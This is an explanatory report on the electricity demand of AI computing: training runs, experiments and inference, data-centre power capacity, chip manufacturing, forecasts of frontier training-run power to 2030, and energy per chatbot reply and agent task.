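# AI's demand for electricity and its effect on how chips are made

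## How does computing turn into demand for electricity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do very large amounts of arithmetic. The chips that do this arithmetic run on electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Most of the recent growth in AI computing comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as Claude Code. Companies develop and run these models in data centres, buildings full of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI computing worldwide used tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

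Electricity on that scale is hard to find in one place at short notice, so an owner with a fixed supply of power wants the chips that do the most work with it. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) call power a tighter limit on AI than the supply of chips. Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand.

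### Three uses of compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and it is the unit of AI arithmetic. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the number of calculations and the capacity to do them.

The most common AI chip of 2024, Nvidia's H100, can do about 990 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits, and twice that at 8 bits. Companies own mixtures of chips, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divides a system's peak speed at the lowest precision its chips support by the 8-bit speed of one H100. This measure leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in how much useful work they do.

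Training is the computation that produces a model. The program starts with arbitrary numerical settings, makes predictions about a huge body of text, measures its errors, adjusts the settings and repeats. Training one of the most capable recent models takes around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Experiments are all the research computation other than the final training run, including test runs, abandoned approaches, and whole models that nobody outside the company sees. Ostrovsky, citing Epoch AI's research, reports that companies use many times as much compute for experiments as for the final run.

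Inference means running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. One chatbot reply takes on the order of 10^14 FLOP, so about a trillion replies take as much computation as one frontier training run. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months, while the load that inference puts on a data centre rises and falls with the number of people using the model.

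### From calculations to watts

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Grid planners care mostly about power, because wires and power stations must be able to handle the highest load. Fuel use and the electricity bill depend on energy.

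One identity connects computing to power:

power = calculations per second ÷ (FLOP per joule × utilisation) × overhead

The calculations per second include only those the model needs. FLOP per joule measures the chip's energy efficiency as its peak speed divided by its rated power. By this measure, an H100, with a rated power of 700 watts, performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that it reaches only 35 to 40% on very large training runs. The rest is lost to slow communication, repeated work, waiting for the slowest machine in the group and hardware failures. Low utilisation increases the electricity needed for a given amount of work because a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of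 its rated power.

Overhead covers everything on the site that uses electricity besides the AI chips. The industry uses a narrower measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. PUE reflects cooling and the losses in converting high-voltage current to the low voltages that chips need. It doesn't treat the ordinary processors, network switches and storage around the AI chips as overhead, because they are computing equipment. The overhead in the identity includes both, so it is a good deal larger than any PUE figure a company advertises.

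An H100 chip draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball add 575 watts for its share of the server, then about 10% for storage, switches and similar equipment, for a total of 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment per chip. Meta's planners independently arrived at nearly the same number, listing 108,000 H100s for 150 megawatts (MW), or 1.39 kW each. At 1.4 kW per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 140 MW and uses 336 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 100 days.

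The identity gives the same answer when we start from the cluster's computing rate. At 40% utilisation the cluster does about 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s. Dividing that rate by the product of 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule and the 0.4 utilisation gives 70 MW for the chips alone, and an overhead factor of 2 brings the total to 140 MW. Over the 100 days the cluster completes about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than enough for a frontier training run.

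### Capacity and consumption

That 140 MW figure needs correcting because it leaves out cooling and assumes that every machine runs at its rated power, which is a maximum set by the manufacturer.

AI servers draw less than their rated power in practice. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server was rated at 10.2 kW but drew at most 8.4 kW. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined those readings with data from a commercial operator's multi-server runs and found that even heavy training workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rating. Estimates made by multiplying rated power by time, a common method, differed from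 the measured values by 27 to 37%.

The best American figure for cooling and conversion comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which estimates an average PUE of 1.145 for facilities that serve AI. With both corrections, the example cluster draws about 126 MW and uses 300 GWh. The uncorrected estimate of 336 GWh is only about a tenth too high because the two errors mostly cancel.

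Gigawatt figures in the news usually describe capacity rather than average use. Data centre operators size their buildings by what SemiAnalysis calls critical IT power, the maximum that the computing equipment can draw. They request a larger connection from the grid to cover cooling, spare equipment and a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that average use of these connections is around 50%, but warn that the evidence is thin. Their central forecast is that all American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. At 50% use, the sites would need 148 GW of grid connections, so multiplying that capacity by the hours in a year would overstate consumption by a factor of two.

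Another capacity estimate, from Epoch AI, is 30 GW for the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Its analysts multiplied the rated power of the chips sold since 2022 by 2.5 to account for overhead. They say the total assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time.

Energy forecasters use "utilisation" differently. Smith and colleagues mean a server's average workload over a year, including idle hours. They assume 80% for training servers and, by 2030, 20% for inference servers, because there must be enough inference servers to handle the busiest hour, and they get little work at night. Both numbers come from conversations with industry experts and are supported by almost no measurement. A training server that is 80% utilised in this sense may still achieve only 40% of its peak FLOP/s while it is working.

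### Where the power goes

Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimated the split in December 2025 for a site at peak load. For each watt the chips use, the whole server uses 1.53 watts. Equipment outside the servers multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4, which brings the total to 2.44 watts. The shares below are calculated from these three factors and add up to 101% because of rounding.

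| Use | Share of facility power at peak |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 41% |
| Rest of the server: ordinary processors, links between chips, storage | 22% |
| Other computing equipment: network switches, management machines | 9% |
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 29% |

Most of these numbers come from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems, so they are design values rather than measurements from a working building. The factor of 1.4 is also a peak value. Chillers work hardest on hot days, and Meta's engineers recorded short periods in summer when cooling took more power than planned. Using the Berkeley Lab's average of 1.145 instead raises the chips' share from 40% to about half. The 40% figure is the right one for sizing a site's power supply, but half is a better estimate of the chips' share of energy over a year.

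Cooling takes so much electricity because the chips are packed closely together so that signals can travel between them quickly. One Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs (the type of chip to which the H100 belongs) and draws more than 100 kW. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove the heat at the higher density, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. Chillers outside the building, which are in effect large refrigerators, then release the heat to the air.

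### Why power keeps growing

If utilisation and overhead stay the same, growth in power equals growth in compute divided by growth in efficiency. Pilz and colleagues tracked the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while FLOP per joule, measured for the whole facility, grew by a factor of 1.34. These figures imply that power grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year, close to the annual doubling they estimated separately. Epoch AI estimates that power for frontier training runs grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. Its newer *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, still well behind the growth in demand.

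The other two terms, PUE and utilisation, can't close the gap for long because each has a limit. A perfect PUE of 1.0 would save a facility at 1.145 only 13% of its power. Raising utilisation from 40% to an unattainable 100% would let the same chips do 2.5 times as much computing, which equals one year of growth at the rate Pilz and colleagues found. Only slower growth in computing or more FLOP per joule can restrain electricity demand for longer, and physics limits how far FLOP per joule can rise.

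A new generation of chips can do much more computing with the same supply of electricity. Meta's planners projected that 86,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work as 108,000 H100s within the same 150 MW.

### How a chip is made

Chips begin as wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. Factories called fabs turn wafers into chips by building billions of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and wiring them together in layers. Nearly all chips today use the same kind of silicon transistor technology, called CMOS.

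The central step is lithography, which works somewhat like printing a photograph. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and other machines then etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material there. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times with different patterns, which takes months for a wafer of advanced chips. For the finest layers, the machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows smaller features. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells those machines.

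Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a process node and give it a name such as 3-nanometre or 2-nanometre. The names once referred to a real dimension on the chip but are now little more than labels. A newer node still fits more transistors into the same area, and each transistor needs less energy to switch, which is one of the main reasons newer chips do more FLOP per joule.

Finally, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. An H100's die is unusually large, so only about sixty fit on a wafer, and some of those will have defects.

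A processor die is no use for AI on its own, because it can hold only a small fraction of a model's data. The rest sits in high-bandwidth memory, a stack of thin memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections. This memory comes from separate fabs, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. When the memory can't deliver data as fast as the processor can use it, the arithmetic units stand idle and utilisation falls.

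Packaging joins the parts. For most AI chips, a factory mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, then fixes the assembly to a larger carrier that plugs into the server. Keeping the parts millimetres apart saves time and energy, since moving a number across a circuit board can take far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. Processor dies, memory stacks and packaging come from different production lines, and a shortage of any one of them delays the finished chip.

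## How much power do training and experiments take?

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, so analysts estimate energy use from what the companies spend. Research compute consists of final training runs and experiments.

### How the spending divides

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, as described by The Information and The New York Times. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it added $2 billion to the training figure. Three years would have made the total $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter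 of 2024, and they presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The analysts then estimated what OpenAI paid for the final runs behind the models it released over roughly the same period. GPT-4.5 was the largest. They put its cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, its duration at 90 to 165 days and the rent at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of those ranges multiply to $130 million and the high ends to $1.2 billion, with a middle value near $400 million. For the other models they estimated the number of calculations and converted it into money:

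cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million H100-hours at 25% utilisation, which costs about $22 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI's final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of its spending on research compute.

The OpenAI estimate covers only one company in one year. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, which required them to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the same method to both companies. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

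These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. Denain and Wu give utilisation during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, as 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another. Z.ai's accounts cover only the computing it rented for research, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%. None of these problems is large enough to make final runs the larger part.

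The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as research compute. It estimates inference spending at $2.7 billion by assuming that, with a gross margin of 40%, the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue paid for inference.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share of the two |
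|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, slightly less than the table's figure for nine of those months. Either the two calculations count different things or one of them is wrong.

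Anthropic's spending has since grown a great deal. Its share prospectus lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter alone. Both figures are totals, so we can't tell from them whether research kept its 60% share while revenue rose quickly.

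Older disclosures from companies with large established products show a different split, with inference taking the largest share. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2022 paper in which Google's researchers put inference at 60% of the company's machine-learning energy over three years. Facebook's engineers reported a split of 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Both companies' figures measure power or energy, which is more useful here than dollars, but they predate the race to build very large language models.

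Companies pay for so many experiments because a failed final run costs far more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to know the algorithm is right before committing to a large run. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already worked. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. AI systems that design and run experiments themselves would increase the compute used for experiments, which already make up most of research compute.

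### From dollars to energy

The same spending on experiments and final training runs may not buy the same number of FLOP. A company that rents chips by the hour pays the same whether they are busy or idle, and chips are idle more often during experiments, between runs, after failed jobs and while engineers look for bugs. If utilisation were 20% in experiments and 40% in final runs, a dollar spent on experiments would buy half as many FLOP.

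The gap in energy is probably smaller. Low utilisation barely reduces a working chip's power, so energy follows chip-hours more closely than it follows FLOP. But spending is also only a rough guide to energy, because chips draw less power between jobs and the rent per chip-hour varies by a factor of two.

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in units of power, which makes it possible to check how rough this estimate is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts that capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so the average for 2024 was near 0.4 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the figures most likely refer to IT power, which leaves out cooling. OpenAI's $6.8 billion would have rented 388,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour, or 540 MW at 1.4 kW each. At $3 an hour it would have rented 259,000, or 360 MW. The two methods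 agree reasonably well if OpenAI paid towards the top of the price range.

If energy use was proportional to spending, research accounted for about 0.3 GW of that 0.4 GW average, and final training runs for only about 30 MW. Nearly all the energy OpenAI used for research in 2024 therefore went to experiments. GPT-4.5's cluster would have drawn between 56 and 140 MW while running, but it ran for only three to five months.

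In August 2025 Epoch AI described AI's power demand as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. OpenAI's accounts loosely fit that description, with $3 billion for training, $2 billion for experiments and $1.8 billion for inference, but only if "training" includes many runs that never led to a released model. Final runs alone took about 7% of the total.

### The forecast for the largest run

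A final run matters to electricity planners out of proportion to its energy, because it needs all its power at once and has usually needed it in one place. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is an American non-profit that does energy research. It hired Epoch AI to forecast the peak power of the largest run up to 2030, and they published the result in August 2025. The method rests on one relation:

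growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in FLOP per joule × growth in run length)

Power depends on run length because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips and so draws half the power, though it uses the same energy.

Training compute for the ten largest models of their time has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Developers keep increasing it because models improve predictably with more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. EPRI assumes the same growth rate up to 2030 but calls that rate the main thing to watch. The cluster that trained xAI's Grok 3 cost an estimated $7 billion, and at this pace a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

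Estimates of efficiency growth depend on which chips the analyst counts. Efficiency, measured in FLOP per joule, improved by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips, with an interval of 30 to 60%, but by only 26% a year across a broader set of 47 GPUs. Nvidia's B200 came two years after the H100 and was 62% more efficient, a gain of 27% a year. EPRI averages 26% and 40% to get its low assumption of 33%. Its high assumption of 52% adds a one-time doubling of efficiency, spread over five years, from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 during training.

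The length of training runs has grown by 26% a year since 2010 among notable models, and by about 50% a year since 2018 among the largest ones. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days. Another six years of growth at 26% would bring them to 400 days, close to the longest run worth doing. If a run lasts more than about 15 months, a competitor that starts later, with newer chips and better algorithms, can finish at the same time with a better model. Competition pushes developers to release models sooner than that, so EPRI's forecast assumes that run length will grow more slowly than in the past, by 10 to 20% a year.

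Rounded historical values give annual power growth of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27 times, close to the 2.2 times that the researchers measured directly from the power of the clusters that trained frontier models. The match depends partly on the choice of inputs. With the 50% annual growth in run length that applies to the largest models, 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5) gives 2.0, which is closer to the annual doubling that Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as in some summaries of the trend, the first calculation would give 2.8.

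Power grew 2.2 times a year in the past. The middle values of the assumptions for the future give 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.57. The researchers drew many random combinations from the three ranges and found a median of 2.6 times a year, with four-fifths of the results between 2.2 and 2.9. Power grows faster in these projections than in the past because companies can no longer rely as much on longer runs.

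### What separates 4 GW from 16 GW

EPRI concludes that the largest training run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. An appendix gives a baseline of about 80 MW, which reproduces the 2030 range (80 MW × 2.2^5 is 4.1 GW, and 80 MW × 2.9^5 is 16.4 GW). The median growth rate leads to 9.5 GW. The main text instead gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, which would lead to between 5 and 21 GW five years later.

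The difference between growth of 2.2 and 2.9 times a year compounds to a factor of four over five years. The last column below, calculated from EPRI's ranges, gives the ratio between the highest and lowest power in 2030 when one factor varies across its range and the other two stay fixed.

| Factor | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year | Effect on power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times | 4.7 times |
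| FLOP per joule | 26 to 40% | 33 to 52% | 1.9 times |
| Run length | 26 to 50% | 10 to 20% | 1.5 times |

Training compute matters most. If the historical trend continues, a training run would reach 4 GW. It would reach 16 GW only if training compute kept growing at least as fast as it has since 2018, chips improved at the slower rate, and companies responded to the limit on run length by building larger clusters.

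That last condition is doubtful, as EPRI acknowledges. Training compute depends partly on run length, so a company that can't run for longer might accept a smaller increase in compute. More efficient chips may not reduce demand for power, because when power is scarce a company may use them to train a larger model with the same electricity. The forecast also doesn't include any limit on how much power utilities can supply. For these reasons, the lower half of the range deserves more weight than the upper half.

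### The largest sites so far

Fifteen months after the forecast, the largest data centres could supply the power it projected. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Analysts estimate these capacities from permits, satellite images of cooling equipment and, where known, chip counts. About 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

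EPRI's forecast, which includes cooling, implies that the largest single training run in November 2026 would need 340 to 570 MW. With Epoch AI's usual 20% allowance for cooling at Amazon's sites, New Carlisle would need about 1.24 GW at its peak, so it has at least twice the capacity the run would need.

The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range. Measuring only from the first record in the series, 237 MW at a Google site in August 2024, to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in October 2026 gives a longer doubling time of a little over 12 months.

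Sites under construction suggest slower growth than a doubling every ten months. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, when a ten-month doubling would require about 3,800 MW. By the start of 2030, the record for power capacity would be almost 15 GW if it kept doubling every ten months, but about 5 GW at the pace of the planned sites. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation is between the two, at 9 GW for the leading supercomputer in June 2030, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. Developers could still announce larger projects, since they have taken some of the biggest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

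So far, builders have kept close to their plans. In 2025 EPRI listed Abilene at 1.2 GW for 2026. The site's 824 MW of IT power comes to between 1.0 and 1.15 GW with cooling. EPRI listed Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 1.5 GW by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI now expects 1.7 GW there in January 2028.

The sites also provide a check on the efficiency assumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. Dividing one growth rate by the other implies that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, in the middle of EPRI's range of 33 to 52%. These trends cover only the record holders, and the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 above New Carlisle in computing capacity, although Colossus 2 has less power.

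### Runs haven't kept up with sites

A site's capacity is an upper limit on the power any run inside it can use, and companies divide their sites among many jobs. Colossus 2, for example, already serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. He expects Fairwater to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

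Evidence about the runs themselves is much less favourable to the forecast. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's database to put the record for power at only a little over 100 MW in August 2026, when the forecast implied 280 to 440 MW. Poleg estimates that the record has risen about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, or roughly 1.6 times a year.

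Secrecy explains some of the gap. Developers have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate how much power a training run uses, and months pass between the start of a run and the release of its model. A 300 MW run could have taken place without appearing in the database.

Another explanation is that final runs really stopped growing for a time. According to Transformer, Grok 4 used more data in its initial training than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Other companies were using their compute for experiments to find methods that would make the next large run worthwhile. That fits the spending figures, in which experiments account for far more than final runs.

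Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't separate them using public information. The forecast has held up well as an estimate of how large a training run the industry could power, but nothing after early 2025 confirms its predictions of how much power final runs draw. This distinction matters less for total demand, because a gigawatt site that isn't doing a final run will be doing experiments or inference instead.

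### One run across many sites

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a frontier training run would need a 5 GW networked cluster by 2027. No single site on Epoch AI's list will be close to that size by then, so the company would have to link several. Power lines also limit how much power a site can get, since the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

Developers have already trained models across more than one site. Google trained its Gemini models in data centres in separate metropolitan areas, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 as another model that one developer trained across many locations.

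Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what the same approach would take at 10 GW. The design uses 23 sites, although the paper's summary mentions a dozen. Each site is beside a gas power station in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre connects them. Together, the sites would house about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs, which could complete 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training took.

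In this method, called data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model. The sites divide each batch of text among themselves, and each site calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the errors on its share. The sites then exchange and combine their results and make the same update to every copy before starting the next batch. Only this exchange crosses the long-distance network, but it has to happen once per batch.

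The design allows the exchange to take at most 5% as long as the computing:

- **Time per batch.** The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. The exchange must therefore fit into about a quarter of a second.
- **Distance.** Light in a fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.
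- **Volume.** The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites send 16 bits for each, about 1.15 million billion bits in all. A link carrying 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second moves them in 190 milliseconds.

The total is a little under 220 milliseconds. In the worst case, with the chips idle during every exchange, the run would take five days longer. In practice, the sites could begin sending some results before they finished calculating the rest.

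A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but would add less than 1% to the cost of building and equipping the data centres. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and filling them with Nvidia's racks another $150 billion.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they stop helping the model learn. The value of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models. The largest batch in the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the sites would have to exchange results every 0.27 seconds, and the same network would make the run about 80% longer. More fibre would shorten the delay, but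 even with unlimited capacity, the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add about 9% to the run.

The internet is far too slow for this design. At 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home connection, a single exchange would take more than 200 days. Volunteer and start-up projects that train over the internet use methods that send much less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that their runs are growing about twentyfold a year, but that the projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

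Even with dedicated fibre, companies have good reasons to prefer one campus. Every long link adds a possible failure, and 23 sites need 23 sets of permits and construction crews, plus permission to lay cable across state lines. A future training method might also need faster communication than the fibre could provide. But utilities are more willing to sign several contracts of a few hundred megawatts than one for 10 GW, because they could find other customers for the smaller amounts if an AI company went bankrupt. Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the American grid already take over 55 months.

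Some kinds of training are easier to spread across sites than the one in Epoch AI's design. In reinforcement learning, different sites can generate a model's attempts at tasks with little communication between them. Sites also need little communication to produce artificial training data. Most experiments are smaller than the final run and separate from one another, so a company can place them wherever it has power. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link them only when they have no better option. It expects runs above 10 GW to be spread over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Linking sites eases the load on any one part of the grid but does not reduce the total power the run needs.

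## How much power does inference take, and can efficiency hold it down?

Inference used less compute than research at the AI developers for which analysts have estimated spending. But it grows with every new user and application, and a single request can take anywhere from a fraction of a watt-hour to several hundred watt-hours.

### What sets the energy of a request

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for every token in a part of memory called the cache. In decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the cached results for all the text so far. The arithmetic units are busy during prefill but spend most of decoding waiting for data from memory.

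Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, estimates the computation and memory traffic needed to run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Each token uses only 32 billion of them, at two operations each, so it takes about 64 billion FLOP plus the work of relating it to earlier text. The full set of parameters fills 500 gigabytes (GB). A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs can read them once and write the next token for every user it is serving, a practice known as batching. Each token accounts for 5 GB of parameter traffic with 100 users, and less than 0.6 GB with 870. Beyond roughly 870 users, computation becomes the limit, and adding users saves nothing more.

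Users can't share cached text in the same way, because each has a different conversation. At 8,000 tokens of context, the cache adds about 0.28 GB of traffic per token, and this traffic grows with the length of the text. Emberson and Sevilla checked their model against published speed tests and estimated that a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts. At a little over 100 kW per rack, a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.07 Wh before cooling. Their estimate of the world's capacity falls by a factor of 40 when prompts lengthen to 128,000 tokens, so the same answer would take about 3 Wh. That assumes the chips process the whole prompt from scratch, which they can often avoid.

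Batching, or processing several requests together, can greatly reduce the energy used per token. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a two-GPU server running a 27-billion-parameter model. When requests rose from one to sixteen a second, GPU power rose by only a fifth while output nearly quadrupled, so the whole server's energy fell from 3.0 to 0.9 joules per output token. Maths problems handled one at a time took 30 joules per token. The GPUs accounted for only 55 to 59% of the server's energy, so metering the GPUs alone misses more than two-fifths of it.

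### A chatbot reply

Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which the journal Joule later published, estimate the energy of a reply from four quantities:

energy = tokens written × (server power ÷ tokens per second) × PUE

Their median for models with more than 200 billion parameters is 0.31 Wh per reply, and half their results lie between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The median corresponds to a server with eight H100s that draws 7.1 kW and generates about 2,300 tokens a second across all users. That is 3.1 joules per token, or 930 joules for a 300-token answer, which data-center overhead (a PUE of 1.2) raises to 0.31 Wh. They estimate that a reply takes 0.39 Wh with the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.09 Wh with the 70-billion version. For a whole fleet, they add another 31%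 to cover networking, spare servers and periods of low demand.

The companies' own figures are close to this. Google gave 0.24 Wh for its median Gemini text prompt in 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Neither said how long the prompts and answers were, which the software developer Simon Couch complains about in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026). Altman didn't explain how he got his figure. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so its figure isn't the median of individual prompts.

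Ostrovsky reports that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to respond to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Some earlier estimates were much higher, including a widely repeated 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT in 2023. Oviedo and colleagues argue that these were 4 to 20 times too high because they left out batching and other techniques that large services use.

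### Reasoning and agents

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that requests with a median of 5,000 output tokens use 3.9 Wh each, about thirteen times the energy of an ordinary reply. In the published version of their paper, they attribute the increase to the extra tokens and to the fact that a server can handle fewer long requests at once.

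An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a file search or a test run, and feeds the results back until the task is finished. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* describes benchmarks, cited by the International Energy Agency (IEA), in which agent and reasoning tasks used from several to tens of watt-hours. Those tasks involved only four to six model calls. The readings covered only the GPUs, and energy use for the whole facility could be up to twice as much.

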